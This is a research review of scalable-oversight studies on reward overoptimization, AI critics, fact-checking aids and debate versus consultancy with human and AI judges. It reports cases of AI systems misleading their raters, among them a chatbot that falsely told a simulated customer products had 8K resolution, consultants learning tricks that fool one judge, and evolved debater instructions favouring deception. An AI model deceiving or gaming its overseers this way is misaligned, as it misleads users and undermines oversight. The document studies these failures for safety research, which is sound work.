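Wen's team measured each policy only before and after training, so neither case can show a peak or a slope. If correctness is about the same at both points, it may have stayed flat throughout or risen and fallen back. The size of the drift is also hard to generalize to other settings, because the raters were in a hurry, the team did not compare people of different skill, and the policies were small even for 2024. A stronger policy could gain more reward by being right, but it could also argue better when wrong.

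The summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues includes a curve based on people's preferences, but those preferences were also the measure of quality, so the curve's fall shows only the reward model's errors.

An earlier summarization project had ended with summaries that its raters considered good and its researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). This is good evidence that raters and researchers wanted the same things from a summary, but we can't tell from this average whether they would have agreed as often on the most heavily optimized summaries.

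A measure can lose its value as outputs improve, even if nobody has optimized for it. The same study also tested ROUGE, a simpler measure that scores a summary by its overlap with one written by a person. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from a policy trained only to imitate human examples, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback.

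No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed human raters' errors through several stages of training. The closest, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used simulated raters. A chatbot advised a customer, played by a 70-billion-parameter AI model, who could not see all the product details. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price. During training, the customer's satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, so on average the customer would have done better buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although none of the products did.

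The true score fell from the start of training, so this curve has no peak either. When the simulated customer rated the chatbot only after learning how the purchase had turned out, the true score rose throughout training. Giving the rater better information can therefore reverse the curve's direction, at least when the rater is an AI model. Real people took part only in a separate user study, where chatbots trained on hindsight ratings gave them better outcomes and left them more satisfied.

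Studies usually leave out human raters because having people score so many outputs is impractical. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an AI judge to measure quality because it had to evaluate thousands of outputs from hundreds of training checkpoints. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. Two of its authors hand-scored outputs from 24 points in training to check its AI judge, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, nobody checked the human scores against an answer key.

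A coarser human curve would be feasible. At ten minutes each, 250 programs take about 42 hours to judge, so judging that many at each of ten stages in the training of Wen's programming policy would take a little over 400 hours. That is less than the thousands of hours of raters' time that Stiennon and colleagues used for their training data alone.

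## Do AI-written critiques make human raters more accurate?

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters working alone approved many wrong answers and programs because they were looking for different flaws. AI critics help people find more flaws, but it is less clear whether they make people's final verdicts more accurate, and some kinds of help make those verdicts worse. The evidence comes from raters judging fixed sets of outputs, and nobody trained a policy on their verdicts.

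### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries that each answered a question about a passage, such as what a story's setting was. One model wrote summaries and criticized them. It learned both tasks from human examples, without reinforcement learning.

For each question, the team collected three summaries: one from the model, an honest one from a person, and one in which the same person had hidden a flaw. Six people then looked for flaws, two per summary. One of each pair worked without help, and the other saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

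Raters who were given AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. Without them, raters criticized 54% of the model's summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With them, raters criticized 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9. The assisted raters took a little longer, but only because they had more critiques to write down.

Raters with help might list more complaints only because they accept bad critiques. The deliberately flawed summaries provide a check, because the person who hid each flaw knew what it was. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries also considered 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not, so help barely lowered the raters' standards.

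Most of the extra flaws were minor, typically something the summary had left out, though raters found more serious errors too. Even with help, they missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

Listing flaws is also a different task from giving the verdicts that train a policy. The team had first tested whether critiques improved people's choices between two answers, using the pooled choice of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques written by people clearly improved the choices. Those written by the model produced small gains that could have been noise, and the team moved on to the easier task of finding flaws. The standard was also weak, because if all five people made the same mistake, a rater who avoided it with the help of a critique would have counted as wrong.

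### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

A critic has to improve along with the policy. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability, each criticizing its own summaries. People found flaws in the most capable model's summaries about 20% less often than in the weakest model's. But when a summary had a flaw, the more capable models were more likely to write a critique that people found helpful. The models' skill at criticism grew faster than their skill at writing summaries that were hard to fault.

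This trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as alphabetizing words, and the team did not know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic. That is the case that matters for overoptimization, because reinforcement learning would reward the writer for hiding flaws.

The models also failed to mention some flaws that they could apparently detect. To measure this, the team had a model write two summaries and then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary to which the model assigned a lower probability of containing a flaw, which it had learned to estimate. In the second, the model criticized both summaries, a person rated how serious each critique was, and the team took the summary with the milder one. Choosing by the model's probabilities gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and this gap was about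 as wide for large models as for small ones.

A critic with such a gap leaves the rater unaware of problems it could have raised. But part of the gap may be harmless. For example, the model might recognize the style of a contributor whose summaries often have flaws, without having found any flaw in this one. The gap also depends on the task, and was reversed for adding numbers and for a reading test, where a program checked the critiques.

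### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that critiques code. Unlike the summary critic, it was trained with reinforcement learning.

Training a critic on human feedback runs into the problem that the critic is meant to solve, because a person rating a critique of a program may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or what else the critique should have mentioned. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. When they then ranked several critiques of the altered code, they already knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The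 team then trained the critic against a reward model built from these rankings.

The team tested CriticGPT on further planted bugs and on natural ones that raters had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary training data. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases for natural bugs. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors, had a median of five years' Python experience, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors preferred the AI critiques more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, and even ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of these bugs than the reviewers did. The team attributes this mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

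These tests leave out the bugs that matter most for the rater gap, those that no rater would have suspected. People had already noticed every natural bug in the tests and had thought up every planted one, so the tests can't measure how often a critic exposes such bugs.

The researchers also tested reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft. These reviewers often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. Contractors preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided reviewers 60% of the time. Reviewers working with CriticGPT covered the serious problems much more often than reviewers alone, but no more often than CriticGPT alone. The reviewers contributed by removing false complaints.

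### Invented bugs

CriticGPT reported nonexistent or trivial bugs much more often than people did, and the teams' rate was in between. In one published example, CriticGPT correctly warned that a check on file locations was insecure, but exaggerated the seriousness of several other issues in the same program.

Real and invented bugs tend to come together, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both. The team made the balance adjustable by searching over 28 candidate critiques of each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

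reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but raise more false alarms. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone at the same level of thoroughness.

Nobody knows which value of λ is best for training a policy. A rater may approve an incorrect program because the critic missed a bug, or reject a correct one because the critic invented a bug. If a critic made raters reject the same proportion of correct and incorrect programs, the share of approved programs that are correct would not improve. McAleese and colleagues wanted to collect separate training data at each setting and compare the resulting policies, but this was too expensive.

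### Do the verdicts improve?

The team tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, another person read the critique and reconsidered the example. In 24% of these cases, the critique exposed a problem that led this person to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater disagreed that strongly only 6% of the time. This suggests that real training data contained errors that a critic could expose. But the comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only examples in which it had reported a problem. There was also no answer key to show which ratings were right.

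In one experiment, researchers sampled ChatGPT many times on hard programming contest problems until they had, for each problem, one solution that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. AI-written critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy, even though there was room for improvement, since accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder.

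McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contest was uneven, because ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem while an early version of the critic had written just one critique of each solution. If that explains the result, the result matters for overoptimization, which also gives the policy many attempts to get past the rater.

Both critics are far behind current models, so their success rates are a poor guide to what a critic could find today. The later experiments with human raters examine how people use an assistant that is usually more accurate than they are, a problem that has become more pressing since then.

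### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) asked people to judge whether individual sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. The gold label was the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers. The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted the relevant evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

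On 1,918 sentences, this AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, so raters would have done better on average by copying the AI's verdict. The team therefore looked for sentences on which people might be more accurate than the AI. They ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority verdict for just these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

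The team then compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group judged the uncertain sentences without AI help, and the other nine each saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What the rater saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
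| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Search results with quoted evidence were the only help that significantly improved accuracy overall. With this help, raters did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, even though they never saw the AI's verdict. Raw search results alone made no difference.

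Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right but seriously hurt their accuracy when it was wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, and it happened even though the raters had read several warnings that the fact-check could mislead them. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem either. The bonus seemed to make unaided raters more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4% without it), but raters who saw the AI's verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters who did not.

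One group saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a single-turn debate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters (64.9%). Jain and colleagues point out that the AI was not trained to argue both sides, and that many raters may have ignored the display because it contained twice as much text as the next longest.

In a later round, the same pool of raters' unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the uncertain sentences, and the display with the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy overall.

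The study got its best result when the team left the uncertain sentences to raters with evidence and took a majority vote. Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But the round with evidence came later and was open to people from all the earlier rounds, so some of the two-point gain may also reflect practice rather than assistance.

### Questioning the assistant, and checking its answer

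A more active rater might do better by cross-examining the AI or researching its claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Confirmation bias*. Their questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), so most participants knew little about these subjects. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

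In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer and could then question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by copying the AI's answers.

Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. They did significantly better on the questions that the AI got wrong, and they generally moved less toward the AI's answer. This fits the idea that hearing the other side protects a rater from a confident mistake. However, the team had not planned to analyze those questions separately, and each participant saw only one.

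Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI's own answer was wrong. The team read these 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the AI had argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants had caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer from separate pieces of information, or both.

Looking for contradictions only works if the AI contradicts itself, and optimization can remove the contradictions, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

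The second experiment gave people web access and more time. For 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 with an argument for it, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 argued for its own answer, whereas in consultancy the answer is assigned. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%.

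The list may just have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. But ten more people who researched the questions without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results offer no evidence that reading the AI's answer made people more accurate.

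The freelancers' research also failed to correct the AI's mistakes. After searching the web, they were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants treated support for any detail of the AI's argument as support for its conclusion. In the Lojban questions, for instance, the AI could translate most of a sentence correctly and still choose the wrong answer because of one word. The increase in confidence persisted in a second wave of the experiment, which paid $15 for each correct answer.

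### A second look at an earlier success

These results contrast with an experiment that Bowman and colleagues published in 2022, in which people talking to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on exam questions that tested factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong answers. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

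They suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. When the person and the model can each correctly answer questions that the other can't, this strategy can make them more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person is bad at judging the model's arguments. The advantage shrinks as models become able to answer nearly every question that the person can.

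The length of the conversations is only weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions would make people talk longer and answer wrong more often, whatever rule they followed. The explanation also covers only half of the original result, because the reanalysis found no such pattern for questions about a text.

Still, it makes deferring to the assistant an important baseline for assisted raters. If the assistant is right 75% of the time and its help raises a rater's accuracy to 71%, her judgment has added nothing, because she would have been right more often by always accepting the assistant's answer. A policy trained on her approval would then face a rater with roughly the assistant's weaknesses and a few of her own.

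### From fewer missed flaws to a later peak

The experiment with planted flaws gives the closest evidence that AI help lowers the false positive rate, which is how often raters approve flawed outputs. Raters missed the planted flaws 55% of the time with help and 73% without. The other studies measured the quality of critiques or overall accuracy, which also depends on how often raters reject correct outputs. Even if raters approve every output whose flaw they miss, the experiment shows an improvement on only one set of outputs. Several other conditions would have to hold before a developer could expect overoptimization to start later.

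Critiques must correct errors that many raters share if they are to do much that collecting more labels could not. Saunders and colleagues thought their unaided raters' mistakes might be mostly occasional carelessness, which more labels could largely correct.

The assistant also has to catch the faults that optimization would favour. CriticGPT may miss some of these, because it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A policy trained against raters who use such a critic could exploit those types of error, such as the time-zone bug in the earlier example.

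Suppose optimization made the AI's fact-checking mistakes more common, while raters' accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts would then outperform unaided raters only if the AI was right on more than about 53% of the sentences. It started at 60.5%, so the margin is small. Raters who saw only the evidence would outperform unaided raters however often the AI was right.

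This calculation overstates the benefit of showing evidence, because optimization would also favour false sentences for which the web offers misleading support. It is less clear whether it overstates or understates the benefit of showing the AI's verdicts, because the AI sometimes calls true sentences false, and a policy gains nothing from those mistakes.

For the decline to be gentler, the assistant must also keep helping raters find the faults that become common after the peak. The failure on contest problems is discouraging, although those solutions were wrong because the problems were hard, not because a policy had been trained to win approval.

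Raters would also gain practice over months of labelling, and in the DeepMind study the best form of help stopped working once raters had practised. An effect measured on beginners may therefore fade during a long training run, even if the policy never learns to exploit the assistant.

None of the four studies compared raters with and without help at several levels of optimization. McAleese and colleagues varied the size of the critic. Saunders and colleagues varied the size of the model that wrote and criticized the summaries, but tested assistance only with the best model. A larger model's answers may also improve without becoming better at deceiving raters, so increasing a model's size is not equivalent to optimizing it more heavily.

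The closest thing to an overoptimization curve is in an appendix to the summarization study. The team had the model write several summaries, asked people how valid and serious a critique of each one was, and kept the summary that did best on those ratings. They measured quality by people's rankings of the summaries. Choosing from four summaries gave better results than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four. Best-of-8 is a KL distance of only about 1.2 nats, so this would be a very early peak. However, the data were noisy, and the team did not repeat the selection with ratings from people who had no critiques, so we can't tell whether the critiques moved the peak.

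## Why did judges become more accurate when debaters were optimized to persuade them?

An experiment on debate came closer than the critique studies to tracing the effect of optimization. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more persuasive in stages and found that AI judges then picked the right answer more often. When the team did the same to a single adviser with no opponent, the judges picked the right answer less often. Judges of the debates seem to have become more accurate mainly because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

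The team optimized the debaters only a little, so the result doesn't show that optimization always makes approval more reliable. If it always did, true quality would have no peak. The team also measured how often the judges were right, which can differ from how often a policy's own answers are right.

### How the experiment worked

The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and had two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters were the experts because they could read the story and the judge could not.

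In a debate, two copies of an AI model defended opposite answers for three rounds. In consultancy, one model defended an assigned answer. Debaters had 150 words per argument and consultants had 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. The limits mattered because AI judges favored longer arguments, even when they were worse. A program also compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

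The team optimized the debaters without training them, mostly through best-of-n. Each debater wrote several versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that had not seen the story either, chose the most convincing one. For some debaters the team also used critique-and-refinement, in which the debater revised a draft after another model criticized it, but this worked less well. Neither method used the answer key, so both optimized only for approval.

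Applying these methods to four language models produced 20 debaters, which competed in a tournament. Each received an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 points above Anthropic's unoptimized Claude 2.1, so it should win about 69% of their debates. To measure judge accuracy, the team had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions and counted how often the judge chose the right answer.

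### Accuracy with and without an opponent

The table shows judges' accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 as the debaters or consultant.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In the main human test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The figure for people without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. People judging debates came close to the 89% accuracy that readers of the story had achieved in earlier work, and letting them question the debaters made no difference. The AI judge did little better than guessing with a consultant. With a debate, it was still well below the 92.5% it reached when it could read the story.

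Debate also seems to have left fewer shared errors, which collecting more labels cannot remove. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people on the same question raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the AI judge raised accuracy by about four points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancy, which suggests that the consultants were exploiting a consistent weakness in the judge.

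### Why the two trends went in opposite directions

The trends come from AI judges. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two more ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for debaters with a higher overall rating. The copy with the right answer therefore won more often when two copies of a strong debater met than when two copies of a weaker one did.

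The quotations debaters used as evidence probably explain much of the improvement. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and invented fewer, and a story usually contains better quotations for the right answer than for the wrong one. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore helps the debater defending the right answer find evidence that the other debater lacks.

In consultancy, best-of-n helped the consultant more when it was arguing for the wrong answer. The team suggests that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers, so optimization has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. But in debates between the same models, optimization helped the side arguing for the right answer more, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

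Part of the decline follows from how consultancy is scored. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In 100 consultancies, 50 consultants defend a wrong answer. A judge who agrees with 90 of the 100 can reject at most ten of the wrong answers, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate has no such limit, because the judge must reject one side however persuasive both are.

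Consultancy resembles approval without assistance, since nobody tells the judge what the consultant left out. Debate resembles approval with an assistant that becomes more persuasive at the same rate as the policy. On this reading, optimization made unassisted approval less informative and assisted approval more informative. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of assistance, because real policies are usually wrong less than half the time and this AI judge was unusually gullible.

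### How far the optimization went

Choosing the best of 16 arguments moves a debater a KL distance of about 1.8 nats, or about 5.5 nats over three rounds, whereas Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n up to about 10 nats. Persuasiveness stopped rising beyond best-of-16, though the best-of-32 debaters were also made more random, which may have hurt them. The debate experiment tested for a trend, not for a point at which judge accuracy would start to fall.

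The trend also reflects differences in capability as well as optimization, and a debater's rating depended more on its language model than on any optimization. Accuracy still rose with best-of-n when the team looked only at Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, but Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

The GPT-4-Turbo judge was also less accurate when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. This matters for the human results because GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments that people read, and nobody optimized the debaters for human approval.

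The team varied debater strength for human judges only in side experiments. In one, people judged debates by each of two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16. They were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, but about equally accurate with both, although AI judges had rated the two far apart (79 and −60). In seven earlier trials, the debaters ranged from GPT-4 without optimization to GPT-4-Turbo with various kinds of optimization. Across these trials and the main test, people's accuracy in debates where they asked no questions stayed between 86% and 92%, but the prompts and the questions being debated also changed. There is therefore some evidence that more capable debaters make human judges more accurate, but almost none about the effect of optimization.

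A later study, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven et al., 2025), evolved the instructions given to debaters over 20 generations, using AI judges and QuALITY questions. Each generation kept the half of the instructions that won more debates, and a model wrote variations on them. Instructions based on rational argument led for most of the run, but instructions to deceive overtook them in the last two generations, which is a possible early sign of trouble. Across instructions, a higher rating still went with higher judge accuracy (a correlation of 0.89). However, that run used only ten questions, and the correlation includes a group of deliberately inept instructions, which makes a high value easier to obtain. Only a longer run could show whether accuracy keeps rising once deception wins.

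### Verified quotations and honest models

The quotation checker gives the judge a few facts that no debater can fake. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in tests with AI judges, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because models defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so on these questions the arguments themselves helped the wrong side more than the right one.

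People relied on the quotations too. In a survey partway through the project, 81% of the human judges who replied said they mostly used quotations to decide. When people chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common cause (present in 67% of cases) was that the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. In consultancy, the most common cause (74%) was that people could not get the consultant to reveal the quotation that would have exposed it.

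Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right. Many real tasks have an equivalent of a verified quotation, such as the result of running a program on a test case. It is harder to think of one for a long-term business plan or a judgment about whether advice is wise.

The debaters' earlier training may also have favored the truth. All of them had been trained with human feedback to be honest, among other things, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The team reduced these concessions by changing the prompts and choosing tempting wrong answers, but could not rule out that some of the correct side's advantage came from the models' reluctance to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this concern, since it found that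 models were most persuasive when defending what they believed. But it also found that models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite view. A policy trained for a long time to win debates might lose its reluctance to lie, which would remove that part of the correct side's advantage.

### What happened when researchers trained the debaters

In an earlier attempt, described in a 2023 progress update, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude 2 to win debates on QuALITY questions before an AI judge. The debaters became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly depend on their strength. Training the judge as well raised its average accuracy from 73% to 78%. In these debates, the debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents.

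Arnesen and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate against itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. Training made the model more likely to produce the speech that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had trained on human verdicts, partly so that it would not agree too readily with consultants. The debaters' win rate against versions of the model from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points.

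Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, winning 50% of the time instead of 36%. But the judge's accuracy didn't change, whereas it rose modestly with debate training. The decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues saw in consultancy may therefore have depended on their judge being more gullible.

Debaters and consultants changed in different ways during training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Trained consultants quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech were repeated from their first. The team also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters that persuaded the original judge also tended to persuade GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked on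 one judge, which is how overoptimization typically begins.

The team compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy to find out which part of debate helps. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge evaluates | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, defending an assigned answer | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
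| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing a case for each answer. They were as accurate after one round, when the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as after two. Refutation, on which Irving and colleagues based their case for debate, made little difference here. This limits what the result implies for tasks such as writing a program, where there may be no second answer to compare with the first, and the assistant has to find the flaw itself.

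### Tasks without a hidden text

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to make the debaters experts, but a future rater may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges on nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

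Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. A judge who answers the question alone is a harder baseline. When the text was hidden, debate beat this baseline for all but the weakest judge. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, one of the two mid-strength judges improved slightly and the other showed no clear gain. The weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, both did worse with debate than alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also includes the condition that a critic must be better at the task than its judge.

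The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker. Judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters when the text was hidden from them, but on the other tasks accuracy was little related to debater strength. Best-of-4 made debaters more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-n was meant to stand in for training. Best-of-4 applies very little optimization, about 0.6 nats per argument, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

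Studies with human judges and no hidden text have also had mixed results. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a 2024 project by David Rein used human feedback to train AI models to debate about code before people who could not program, and the results were mostly negative. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

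*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. In five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as printed human organs. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

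Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. 21% switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4% did the reverse. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with about as many misled as corrected, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A policy optimized for the approval of people like this second group would be rewarded for making them more confident without making them more accurate.

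The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the two groups started from different points. With so few people, chance could explain the gap between their final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8%. Both are far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations, although the questions were different. Results for AI judges depended on the model. Without any prior belief planted in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been chance.

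Carro and colleagues' experiment shows that debate can help people when no text is hidden from them. It did not vary how strong or how optimized the debaters were, so it cannot show whether the benefit would grow or shrink as debaters were optimized.

### Judge accuracy and policy accuracy

Almost all of these experiments measure judge accuracy, or how often the judge's verdict is right. A developer who optimizes for approval ultimately cares about policy accuracy, or how often the policy's own answer is right. Julian Michael, a co-author of the study with trained debaters, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that research so far has made the supervisor more accurate, but the goal is to make the trained model more accurate.

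A more accurate judge can be less useful for improving a policy. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 88 right. A judge who approves every answer is right 88% of the time, but optimizing for her approval cannot improve the policy because she approves right and wrong answers alike. Another judge approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or about 79 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Her verdicts are right only 86% of the time, but 94% of the answers she approves are right, so a developer who keeps only approved answers gets a better policy from the less accurate judge.

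Kenton and colleagues found something like this. Besides assigning sides, they studied cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer the model would have chosen itself. On tasks with a hidden text, that answer was right 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate overall with the consultant because they usually agreed with it and it was usually right, but they also agreed with it when it was wrong. With debate, judges did slightly worse when the model's answer was right and much better when it was wrong. So even where debate lowered judge accuracy, it also lowered the false positive rate, which matters more for training.

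Judges can also be accurate overall and still usually approve one kind of wrong answer, like the time-zone bug in the earlier example. A policy that chooses its own answers will tend toward that kind. Khan and colleagues assigned both answers in advance, so the debaters could not search for such an answer.

### Measuring the policy's own answers

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published an experiment that does let the policy choose its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own solutions to programming problems, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, all of which a computer can check. A second copy criticized each solution, and in some versions the first copy replied. A weaker open model then judged how likely the solution was to be correct.

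For each problem, the team collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. It could then calculate what would happen if the policy, the critic or both selected their best attempts. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, a fully optimized critic chooses the c that makes J as low as possible, and a fully optimized policy chooses the a that maximizes

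min over c of J(a, c)

The policy picks the solution that holds up best against the most damaging critique. The calculation doesn't use an answer key, and the team needed one only to measure how often the chosen solution was correct.

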